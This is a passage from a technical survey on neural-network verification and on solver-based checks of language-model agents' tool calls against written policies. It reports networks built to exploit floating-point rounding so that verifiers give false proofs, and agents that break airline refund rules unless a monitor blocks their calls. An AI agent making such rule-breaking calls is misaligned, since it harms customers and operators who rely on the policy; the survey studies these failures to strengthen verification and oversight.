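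Most neurons compute a long sum, and the order of addition depends on how the computer divides up the work. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) lists hardware, memory size, software libraries and the number of inputs processed together among the factors that affect this order. On parallel hardware the order can change from one run to the next, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input.

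These differences are usually tiny. In single precision, a distance of 0.8 becomes about 0.800000012, and the toy network returns about 0.600000024. That is well below the speed limit of 0.7. If the limit were exactly 0.6, the network would satisfy it in exact arithmetic but exceed it in the vehicle. A test that also ran in single precision would miss the violation, because it would round the 0.6 limit up to the same number.

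A rule can turn a tiny error in its input into a large error in the system's output. The toy rule should stop the vehicle at a distance of 0.249999999, but single precision rounds this distance to 0.25. The rule therefore does not fire, and the network commands a speed of 0.5, which drives the vehicle into the obstacle. A guard band wide enough for the sensor's error would easily cover this rounding error too.

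### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "sound". A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output the network would give in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if its bounds always contain every output the deployed network can produce for the same input.

Many verifiers handle rounding carefully, but only to keep their bounds on f(x) valid. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because it would still analyse the network without rounding, while the vehicle runs it with rounding.

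A verifier that uses interval bounds can have one kind of soundness without the other. A careful interval calculation rounds each lower limit down and each upper limit up. For 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, working from left to right, the addition gives a range from 2^53 to 2^53 + 2, and the subtraction gives a range from 0 to 2. This range contains the exact answer, 1, and both results a processor might return, 0 and 2.

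If the verifier combines 2^53 and −2^53 first, nothing needs rounding and the range contains only 1, the exact sum. But a deployed network that adds from left to right returns 0, which is outside that range.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds always contain the exact value, whatever order the verifier performs operations in. The bounds also contain the deployed output if the deployment always uses the same order and the verifier uses that order with the same precision and rounding rules. If the deployment's order can vary, the lower bound is still safe when the verifier uses the order that produces the lowest possible output, and the upper bound is safe when it uses the order that produces the highest. Without such a choice there is no guarantee, because in any environment that allows every order, some order the verifier could use gives bounds that miss a possible output on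 some input.

Finding those extreme orders is hard. Beyond the first hidden layer, a neuron in an ACAS Xu network adds 50 products and a constant, and there are more than 10^78 ways to group 51 numbers into successive additions. Szász and colleagues show that sorting the numbers from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, does not always give the lowest result. They suspect finding the lowest result is NP-hard, as a closely related problem is known to be. Linear bounds and zonotopes have the same weakness, because the tool still has to add numbers in some order to evaluate them.

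Jia and Rinard (2020) warned in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that verification is unsound if it ignores floating-point error. Szász and colleagues later built networks to exploit this weakness, and those networks misled every verifier the team tested. An auditor who does not trust a network's supplier therefore has to treat the deployment environment as part of the claim being verified.

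A tool's description may not make clear which kind of soundness its developers claim. For example, in Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition, PyRAT's developers state that it maintains "floating-point soundness". An auditor would have to ask them whether this covers the deployed network and every order in which that network might add numbers.

### Making the proof cover the deployed arithmetic

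One remedy is to make the deployment deterministic. The operator fixes the processor, the software libraries and the order of operations, and the verifier follows exactly that order. Szász and colleagues consider this a great advantage, but the verifier has to account for every detail. This remedy suits a flight computer that runs one fixed program better than a cloud service that spreads requests over several kinds of hardware. A library update that changed the order of operations would invalidate the proof.

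Fixed-point arithmetic also removes the problem of order. Because every number has the same number of digits after the point, the computer can treat them as integers. Adding integers gives the same result in any order unless a total becomes too large to store. Multiplication still rounds, but the rounding error has a known maximum. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to achieve practical soundness, and Jia and Rinard had also suggested quantized networks, which store their numbers at low precision. Converting a network to fixed point changes its outputs, so the auditor has to verify the converted network or include the difference in e.

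Standard error analysis offers a further option, a looser bound that holds for every order of addition. If each addition rounds to the nearest available number, a sum of n numbers satisfies

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ (n − 1) × q × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where q is 2^−53 in double precision and 2^−24 in single. For 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, the right-hand side is about 4. The exact sum is 1, so the computed one must lie between about −3 and 5, which includes both 0 and 1.

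For the ACAS Xu neuron in single precision, rounding also affects the products, and the total error is at most about three millionths of the combined size of the terms. The verifier carries these errors through the later layers to get a value for e. In the toy system, it would prove a limit of 0.7 − e on the exact network, so that the deployed network stays below 0.7.

For ordinary networks, practical soundness may require less computation than Szász and colleagues expect. They think the amount would be prohibitive without strong assumptions about the deployment. A network with huge terms that cancel would get a useless bound, but the verifier would then return "unknown" instead of a false proof. The formula assumes that the library adds up the individual products. Some fast methods for image networks, such as Winograd convolution, rearrange the calculation and would need their own bound.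 Work on the subject continues, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

Rounding can also change verdicts on networks that nobody built to deceive. At VNN-COMP 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another, a problem they had not seen in earlier years. They published a second set of scores, for which they accepted a counterexample if it came within a millionth of violating the property. Under these scores, 382 of SobolBox's proofs, 19 of NNV's, 18 of CORA's, 12 of NeuralSAT's and 2 of PyRAT's changed from correct to wrong. Some of those proofs may be correct for the network in exact arithmetic, but an operator should not rely on a claim that holds by less than a millionth.

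### False proofs and how to find them

A bug in a verifier can make its proofs wrong even for the exact network. Competitions do not always reveal such bugs, because the organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported violation only if its counterexample works. A tool therefore loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

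This safeguard failed at the 2023 competition, reported in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). One benchmark tested whether small changes to an image could alter the label a vision transformer gives it. No participant found a counterexample to any instance, and the Marabou team reported verifying all of them. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *SoundnessBench* that this result was later found to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

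The benchmark was poorly suited to catching such an error because its proposers, the α,β-CROWN team, had filtered out most instances with counterexamples from the version used in 2025. They acknowledge that this version may not reveal unsound verifiers. In their CIFAR-100 benchmark, they deliberately kept some instances with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total.

SoundnessBench takes this idea further by using claims that its designers know to be false. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks on random data, with ten planted counterexamples in each. Most verifiers first search for a counterexample with a quick attack and start a proof only if the attack fails. A planted counterexample therefore tests the proof method only if the attack misses it. To make that more likely, each network was trained to give the wrong label at the planted points and the right label at other points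 that an attack might try.

The team then ran much stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. They discarded every planted counterexample for which an attack succeeded, leaving 206 of the original 260. In two networks the team examined closely, the planted points were on average less than a thousandth away from inputs with the correct label, which helps explain why attacks miss them. Each network also came with ten instances without a planted counterexample, so developers could not assume every claim was false.

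The table shows how many of the false claims each tool reported as proved. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou did not support the transformers, so they were tested on fewer claims.

| Tool | False proofs | Claims attempted |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on units | 10 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | 10 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | 206 |
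| PyRAT | 0 | 186 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 |

All the false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT involved average pooling, which slides a small window across an image and replaces each patch with its average. Both tools compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which treated the window as always moving by its own width. When the window moved by a different amount, the library gave wrong bounds without a warning. The library's developers used the test cases to fix the bug, and both tools now include the fix.

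This case also shows that agreement between tools can mislead an auditor. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which took first and second place in the 2025 competition, agreed on false claims because they shared the faulty code. Independent confirmation requires tools that do not depend on the same library.

Marabou's false proofs involved transformers and a network with the smooth activation function tanh. Marabou's developers suspect a fault in how the verifier works with part of the commercial optimiser Gurobi, but Zhou and colleagues report that the exact cause is still unknown.

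Producing no false proofs does not show that a tool is sound, because a tool that always answered "unknown" would also produce none. PyRAT found no counterexample to any of the false claims, and within the 100-second limit it proved only 25% of the ordinary instances for networks with a single convolutional layer. For many of the false claims, the tools may have run out of time before reaching the step that contains a bug.

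VNN-COMP 2025 included a narrower version of SoundnessBench in its regular track. This version's network uses only fully connected layers, convolutions and ReLUs, so it could not have exposed any of the bugs found with average pooling, tanh or transformers. The public description also states that every claim is false, which removes the protection that the ordinary instances provided. The organisers did not yet use the known answers to decide the score, though they say they will explore this for future contests.

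Another benchmark in the same competition, SAT ReLU, includes both claims known to be true and claims known to be false. Its designer generated 50 logical formulas with a solution and 50 without, then encoded each as a network that can reach a certain output only if the formula has a solution. The benchmark therefore tests both whether a verifier proves true claims and whether it avoids proving false ones.

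### How a certificate records a proof

Benchmarks can reveal bugs in a verifier, but an auditor also wants to know whether a particular answer is right. The auditor can check a counterexample by running the network on it, ideally on the deployed hardware, but needs a certificate to check a claim that no counterexample exists.

For linear constraints, the certificate can be a short list of numbers. Take the toy system when the rule does not fire and only the first ReLU is active. A violation would need x ≤ 0.8 and 2x − 1 > 0.7. The second condition is the same as −2x < −1.7. Doubling the first gives 2x ≤ 1.6, and adding the two results gives

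0 < −0.1,

which is impossible. The certificate is the pair of multipliers (2, 1). To check it, a program confirms that neither multiplier is negative, that x cancels, and that the remaining statement is false. It does not need to know how the solver found them.

Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a list of linear constraints has no solution. For constraints written as Ax ≤ b, the multipliers are a list w of non-negative numbers with wᵀA = 0 and wᵀb < 0. The constraints with positive multipliers also form the kind of conflict explanation used in lazy solving.

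A network needs more than one such list because each ReLU can be active or inactive. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) arranges the cases as a tree. Each branching point splits a ReLU into its two cases, and the end of each branch, called a leaf, contains multipliers that rule out the combination of cases along that branch. A checker confirms that every split covers both cases and that every leaf contains a contradiction. A tree for the toy system could have five leaves, one for each check in the lazy-solving example.

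They built this into Marabou. As the solver tightens the limits on a variable, it records the multipliers that derive each new limit from the constraints of the current case. When two limits contradict each other, the certificate for that leaf is ready. Some deductions come from a ReLU rather than from adding constraints. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. The certificate records these steps separately, and the checker accepts each one only if it follows a rule on an agreed list.

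Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 queries about the ACAS Xu networks. Marabou reported that no counterexample existed for 113 of them, and its certificates contained over 1.46 million leaves. The checker rejected only 77 of those leaves, but they were spread over the proofs for 16 queries. The SMT solver cvc5, which uses more reliable arithmetic, then proved each of the 77 cases in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's conclusions were right despite the faulty steps in its proofs.

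Producing the certificates added an average of 5.7% to Marabou's running time, and checking them usually took considerably less time than solving the queries. These figures come from a version of Marabou that left out some methods for tightening bounds because those methods could not yet produce certificates, so the added time might be higher relative to the full tool. Marabou also simplifies each query before it starts recording the proof, so checking the certificate would not reveal a mistake in that step.

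Certificates can also become very large. A counterexample is always short, but the number of leaves a proof needs may grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. As Isac and colleagues point out, a method that gave a short proof for every true claim would settle the major open problem of whether NP equals coNP. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists.

The checker can contain bugs too, although it is much simpler than the verifier. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a checker written in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover. This checker calculates with exact numbers, so rounding cannot make it accept a false contradiction. Exact calculation tends to be slower, and the checker has several modes that trade some reliability for speed.

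*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) adds a machine-checked proof that the constraints have no solution if suitable multipliers exist, which is the direction of Farkas' lemma that the checker needs. It also proves the link from this result to the original question about the network, and gives a way to convert certificates written in the form that Isac and colleagues used. An auditor then has to trust Imandra instead of all of Marabou.

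Certificates like these would mean the specification language Vehicle no longer had to accept Marabou's results unchecked, but they don't help when a verifier produces no certificates. The VNN-COMP organisers describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal, so verifiers could rank highly in 2025 without producing them.

### Proving the bounding rules once

Researchers can prove that the rules a verifier uses to compute bounds are correct for every network, instead of checking each result. One such rule is the upper line from linear relaxation, ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l), for z between a negative l and a positive h.

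If z is negative, the ReLU returns 0, and the right-hand side is at least 0 because z is at least l. If z is 0 or more, the ReLU returns z, and multiplying both sides by h − l reduces the inequality to z ≤ h. The rule is therefore sound for every l, z and h in the stated ranges.

A small coding error can make such a rule produce false bounds. If a programmer left out the "− l" in the numerator, the toy network's computed upper bound for x from 0.25 to 0.8 would be about 0.055, when the true maximum is 0.6. The verifier would then "prove" a speed limit of 0.1. It could produce many such proofs without crashing before anyone found a counterexample.

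Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2024), in *ConstraintFlow*, created a language for writing bounding rules in tens of lines, compared with thousands in existing libraries. Short rules are easier for people to read and for a program to check. Their automatic check covers networks of any structure up to a chosen size. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) removes that limit with ProveSound, a procedure that represents the network by symbols instead of particular weights and either proves a rule sound or finds a bug in it. The result applies to networks with any number of layers, each with millions of parameters.

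ProveSound and certificates catch different mistakes. Once ProveSound has proved a rule sound, nobody has to check it again for each new network. But the guarantee applies to the rule as written in ConstraintFlow. If a developer reimplements the rule in a fast GPU library, an error in the new code can still cause false proofs. A certificate can catch such an error because it lets the auditor check the result the software produced, but the auditor needs a new certificate for every claim.

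### What a valid certificate leaves uncovered

A certificate shows that a conclusion follows from the verifier's starting constraints, but not that those constraints express what the operator wanted. The embedding gap therefore remains, since the multipliers (2, 1) are equally valid whether x = 1 stands for 20 metres or 10.

The certificate also does not cover whether the model of the world is accurate. A certificate for the cruise-control network would depend on the assumption that the front car never brakes, but would not prove it. Auditors have to test such assumptions with measurements from the place where the system will run.

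Even if the checker calculates exactly, the auditor needs to check the deployed arithmetic separately, because the certificate covers f(x) and the vehicle produces its output from r(x). For the toy system, the auditor would need a certificate for the stricter limit of 0.7 − e, and the rule's threshold would still need its own guard band.

The network that runs may also differ from the one in the file. Vehicle's digital fingerprint of the network file would reveal that someone had replaced the file. But the fingerprint still matches if the deployed software reduces the weights to a lower precision after loading them. The auditor then needs a proof about the converted weights, or a bound on how much the conversion can change the output.

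## Written policies and language-model agents

Airlines write their refund rules as prose for customers and staff. A language model that handles refund requests for an airline has to follow those rules while it uses tools, which are functions in other software that look up a booking, cancel it or issue a refund. Developers call a language model that acts through tools an agent.

The language model is the learned component here, and it is far too large for the methods that bound the outputs of small networks. An auditor can still check the model's tool calls. Each call consists of a function name and a few values, such as a booking number and an amount, so a separate program can inspect it before it is executed. The rules take more work than in the earlier examples because someone must first translate the written policy into logic.

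### From prose to a solver's answer

A typical system works like this:

1. Before deployment, translate the policy into logical rules.
2. When the agent proposes an action, translate the action and its circumstances into facts.
3. Ask an SMT solver whether the rules and facts are compatible with the action being permitted.
4. If they are, run the action. If not, block it and give the agent the rules and facts that conflict, so that it can try something else.

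Language models usually do much of the translation in the first two steps. Some systems use ordinary code instead of the solver. For example, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) at IBM Research compile policy documents into guard code that runs before each of the agent's actions.

Suppose the policy is that customers can have a refund within 24 hours of booking if they have not yet flown any part of the trip. Let h be the number of hours since booking, let f mean that the customer has flown part of the trip, and let r mean that a refund is permitted. A careful translation is:

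r is true exactly when h ≤ 24 and f is false.

A customer who booked 30 hours ago and has not flown asks for a refund, and the agent proposes to pay it. The system records h = 30 and f = false, adds the condition that r is true, and uses the solver to check whether all of these can be true under the rule. The rule makes r true only if h ≤ 24, which contradicts h = 30. The solver finds no solution, so the system blocks the payment. The explanation includes the 24-hour limit and h = 30 but not f, which did not contribute to the conflict. If h were 10, the solver would find a solution and the payment would go through.

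### A correct answer about the wrong rule

Now suppose the translation is:

if h ≤ 24 and f is false, then r is true.

This formula is close to the English wording, but it never forbids a refund. At h = 30 the "if" part is false, so the formula puts no restriction on r. The solver can then make r true, and the airline pays a refund that its policy rules out. The solver's answer is correct for the formula it was given.

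Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, found the same mistake in practice when they ran an automated translator from Amazon on a 1,242-word airline policy. The translation allowed cancellations within 24 hours of booking but did not prohibit later ones, so the solver let violations through.

In the earlier examples, an over-approximation was safe because it represented the system's behaviour. Here the formula represents the specification, so the safe error is to permit less than the policy does. That only blocks legitimate refunds, whereas permitting more lets violations through.

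The effect of an error also depends on which question the solver is given. Winston and colleagues use it to check whether the action *can* be permitted, given the rules and facts, whereas Amazon's own service, which checks statements, tests whether a conclusion *must* be true.

| Rule and recorded facts | Can r be true? | Must r be true? | Does the policy permit a refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rule, h = 10, f = false | yes | yes | yes |
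| Careful rule, h = 30, f = false | no | no | no |
| "If" rule, h = 30, f = false | yes | no | no |
| Careful rule, h = 10, f not recorded | yes | no | only if f is false |
| Rule that leaves out f, h = 10, f = true | yes | yes | no |
| Careful rule, h = 3 recorded but 30 in reality, f = false | yes | yes | no |

The stricter question protects the airline from the one-way rule. It also helps when a fact is missing. If nobody recorded f, the solver can answer the first question by setting f = false, which allows the refund. But neither question detects a condition that a translator dropped or a fact that the language model got wrong, perhaps by relying on the customer's account of the booking time. The embedding gap can also cause a wrong fact, for instance if the booking system and the agent's clock use different time zones.

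If a policy lists only prohibitions, nothing in it forces r to be true, so a system using the stricter question would block every refund until somebody added a rule that anything not prohibited is allowed.

### Can anyone verify the translation?

Proving that a formula matches a paragraph of English requires a formal meaning for the paragraph, which the translation was supposed to supply. Researchers therefore compare translations with one another. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) has a language model produce two descriptions of the same procedure manual independently. One is a list of checks on the agent's tool calls, and the other is a model of which calls the manual allows in each state. A solver then searches for a sequence of calls, up to a fixed length, that one description accepts and the other rejects. For example, if one translation of the refund policy were careful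 and the other one-way, they would give different results for a refund at h = 30.

Anand and colleagues treat neither description as the truth, so a disagreement shows only that at least one is wrong. If both omit the condition about flown trips, the solver finds no disagreement. The two network verifiers had the same weakness and agreed on false claims because they shared a faulty library. *FOL-Proof* (2026) reduces this risk by comparing the language model's formula with one that a deterministic program derives from a linguistic analysis of the sentence. The program is less likely to repeat the model's mistakes.

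A formal proof can cover the later steps. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a specification from the policy, then a checking program and a proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, that the program matches the specification. The proof would still succeed if the specification contained the one-way refund rule. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes rule-based security checks for agents' tools, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness" and recommends testing policies with independently written scenarios. A test at h = 30 would catch the one-way rule if the test's writer had read the policy correctly.

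### Amazon's checks on answers

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's statements against a company's policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) first described the method, and a later version of the paper (An, Bayless and colleagues) has fuller results.

One example shows why a solver is useful. A park charges $50, or 75% of that in low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay part of the price with credits, which cost 60 cents each and count as a dollar, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to what they spend. The question is whether a senior with $35.40 can get in during low season. Without credits the total is $35.75, which is too much, but with 15 credits it is $35.34, so the senior can get in. Two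 Claude models accepted the answer "no", while the solver found the purchase that makes it false.

The service first translates the policy into rules, which a human expert can review. To check a statement, three language models separately translate it into premises and a conclusion, and a solver tests whether the translations agree. The service approves the statement only if the translations agree and the conclusion necessarily follows from the policy.

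An and colleagues at Amazon report "soundness" above 99%, meaning that wrong approvals made up less than 1% of all decisions. This is a measured rate, whereas soundness for the verifiers described earlier is a property to be proved mathematically. The team ran 563 test statements three times each, using policy translations that no human had reviewed.

| Method | "Soundness" | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were right | Share of correct statements approved |
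|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations agree | 99.4% | 10 | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Amazon, one translation | 98.4% | 27 | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Language model as judge, three verdicts agree | 98.2% | 30 | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| LINC, an earlier logic-based system | 99.9% | 1 | 98.7% | 6.6% |

A service that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure, so An and colleagues also report how many correct statements the tested service approved. The third figure matters most to a customer who has just received an approval, and it means that about one approval in 18 was wrong. The headline figure also depends on the mix of statements, two thirds of which were correct in this test. If every statement had been wrong, and the service had approved the same share of wrong statements, it would have scored 98.2%, below Amazon's target of 99%.

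Human review improved the results on Ryanair's refund policy. The automatic translation had turned an opening sentence into a rule denying refunds to passengers who miss a flight that operated, but had not connected it to a later section listing exceptions, such as passengers denied boarding. The two rules contradicted each other, so the service flagged a correct answer about denied boarding as impossible. After several hours of human work, wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0 in 62 tests, and the share of correct statements approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. Only 18 of the tests used statements that the service should have rejected, so the true rate of wrong approvals could be as high as 15% at 95% confidence. The reviewers had also run some of the tests while revising the rules.

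### Solver checks on an agent's actions

Winston and colleagues checked actions rather than statements. They used the airline part of τ²-bench, which has 50 tasks and 13 tools. In this benchmark, an agent serves a simulated customer, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played both roles. Before each restricted tool call, GPT-4o extracted the relevant facts from the conversation, and the solver Z3 checked them against the policy. The agent could revise a blocked plan up to three times.

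Simple prompting produced unusable logic, and repeated repair produced 50 to 60 lines that left out many essential rules. Amazon's translator produced about 600 lines, with about 95% coverage as graded by a language model. The rules were then corrected by hand, partly by running the benchmark and tightening those that proved too loose.

About half of the agent's calls that changed data were invalid without the checker, compared with 29% with it. The agent also made fewer correct calls with the checker, but its overall success rate rose slightly. It became more consistent too. Its chance of succeeding in every attempt at a task fell by 26% as the number of attempts rose from one to four, compared with 40% without the checker.

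For each call, Z3 proves its verdict about the formula and the extracted facts. The 29% is a measured error rate for the whole system, and it is probably too low because the team had used the same benchmark to repair the rules. Some of the calls counted as errors may not have broken the policy, since a call can follow every rule and still be wrong for the task.

Checks on tool calls also don't cover what the agent tells the customer. If the agent promises a refund that the policy forbids, the check blocks the payment, but the customer has already read the promise. An airline would also need something like Amazon's checks on statements.

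### Proving a plan before acting

Blocking one call at a time can leave an agent stuck halfway through a task, and it cannot make the agent take a required later step, such as sending a confirmation email after a refund. *Soteria* (He, Desai et al., 2026) therefore has the agent write a plan before it uses any tools. The plan is a small program with branches, such as "if the customer booked within 24 hours, cancel; otherwise refuse". The program verifier Dafny checks that every path through the plan obeys the formal rules and that the plan cannot get stuck. In the paper's example, Dafny rejects a cancellation plan that never checks whether the customer has already flown.

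The language model can still depart from a verified plan. In a test on airline tasks, an agent using GPT-5.4-mini with verified plans but no other control completed only 80% of runs without a violation. He and colleagues therefore add a monitor that checks each call as the agent makes it. With the monitor, none of the 207 tasks in their main experiment produced a violation with any of four language models. The table shows the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed.

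| Benchmark | Tasks | Model alone | Model alone, no violations | With Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 114 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon (files, documents and terminal) | 43 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Dafny's proof covers the plan and assumes that the tools behave as described. The absence of violations follows largely from the design, because the monitor blocks any call that would break a formal rule, and the score counts violations of those same rules. The score does not measure whether the rules match the written policies. He and colleagues had reviewed the rules clause by clause, but while auditing the results they still found that some needed correcting and others were missing.

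### Predicting the verdict instead of proving it

These systems need a formal version of every rule. *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) trains a predictor on a model checker's verdicts to try to avoid formalizing new rules. The plans being checked are short programs for robots, and the rules are sentences such as "Yield to pedestrians".

In RepV, a language model judges whether a plan obeys a rule and explains its answer. For 400 training plans, the rule also had a formal version, so a model checker could determine the right answer. A small network learned from these examples to predict whether the language model had judged correctly, given the plan and the explanation. For a new rule with no formal version, RepV keeps the language model's verdict if the network predicts that it is right and reverses it otherwise.

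In one case, the language model classified a driving plan as breaking the rule "Always avoiding pedestrians". RepV estimated a 97.1% probability that this verdict was wrong and reversed it, and the model checker confirmed that the plan complied. Yang and colleagues report at least 95% accuracy on driving tasks like those in training, and at least 90% on a legged robot and a drone.

The probability, which they call a guarantee, is a statistical estimate. The network places each plan at a point in a ten-dimensional space, with one cluster for correct judgements and another for mistaken ones. The estimate is the share of matching examples among the calibration examples no farther from the cluster's centre than the new plan. If 97 of 100 such examples match, the estimate is 97%. But if the three mismatches are among the ten examples farthest from the centre, which are the ones most like the new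 plan, only 70% of those ten match. Like conformal bounds, the estimate also assumes that new plans resemble the calibration data, and a drone's plans may not resemble a car's.

Yang and colleagues call a plan "safe" if the language model's judgement of it agrees with the model checker's. A plan that drives into pedestrians therefore counts as "safe" if the language model correctly judges that it breaks the rule. An auditor who took the word in its ordinary meaning would badly misunderstand the results.

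RepV does not save time when a formal rule exists, because the model checker takes less than 0.1 seconds per plan and RepV takes about 2.5. Its advantage is that nobody has to formalise each new rule, but the training labels still depend on formal rules that somebody wrote. The paper's formula for yielding to pedestrians is

G pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity,

where G means "always" and X means "at the next step". Without brackets around everything after G, the usual reading is that the robot must stop only if a pedestrian is present at every moment for ever. This may be just a slip in the printed version, but if the model checker had used the formula in that form, the network would have learned from wrong labels.

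At 90% accuracy, one verdict in ten is wrong, which is too many for deciding whether to pay a refund or drive through a crossing. RepV is better suited to training, where a wrong verdict does less harm. When Yang and colleagues used its estimates to choose training examples for the model that writes the plans, the share of compliant plans rose by 10 to 20%, as measured by the model checker.

### Keeping language models in an assisting role

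Zheng and colleagues argue that no safety claim should rest on the correctness of a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model such as a language model. They write about vehicles, drones and other machines, but the principle also applies to refunds. They would let foundation models interpret scenes, draft specifications and suggest plans, while independent tools check every output for which someone can define "correct". Even a highly capable model would then lack the authority to act on its own.

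This requires an explicit symbolic interface between the model and the rest of the system. Zheng and colleagues want each item that crosses it to include its units, source, period of validity and uncertainty. In the refund system, the language model would pass on "h = 30, from the booking record, checked at 14:05" instead of "the customer booked recently". A checker could then reject any value of h that came only from the customer's message.

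They also want proof that each translation between representations preserves what matters. Such proof is possible when both representations are formal languages. But they acknowledge that a logical specification generated from prose can be consistent and still miss the intended requirement, so people have to review it.

The main objection to this design is that a symbolic interface discards information and so limits what the system can do. Zheng and colleagues accept that information may be lost at each boundary. Suppose a customer explains that her father died the night before her flight. If the interface has only h and f, the system treats her like anyone else who booked 30 hours ago. The airline could add a variable for bereavement, but the language model would then have to classify which messages qualify, and the solver would have to use that classification as given.

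Several results support the objection. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) identifies missing vocabulary as the main obstacle to formalising driving law. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) reports large gains from logic on policies with objective criteria, but limited benefit on those with subjective criteria, such as whether a message is intended to cause harm. It attributes the limited benefit to the language model's mistakes in extracting the facts. On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without it, if runs with violations count as completed.

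On the airline and retail tasks, however, the same model completed far more with Soteria than without it, even when the unrestricted model's violations are ignored. The formal plan showed the agent which steps remained and provided another route when the monitor blocked a call. This kind of interface can therefore help an agent when the policy concerns things a database records, such as dates, payments and flown flights.

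An airline could let the solver decide cases that depend only on such records and send claims of hardship to a person. How much work this saves depends on how often the automatic check can decide a case. In Amazon's main test, the strictest setting approved only about one in seven correct statements, so staff would have had to handle most of the others or ask the chatbot to try again.
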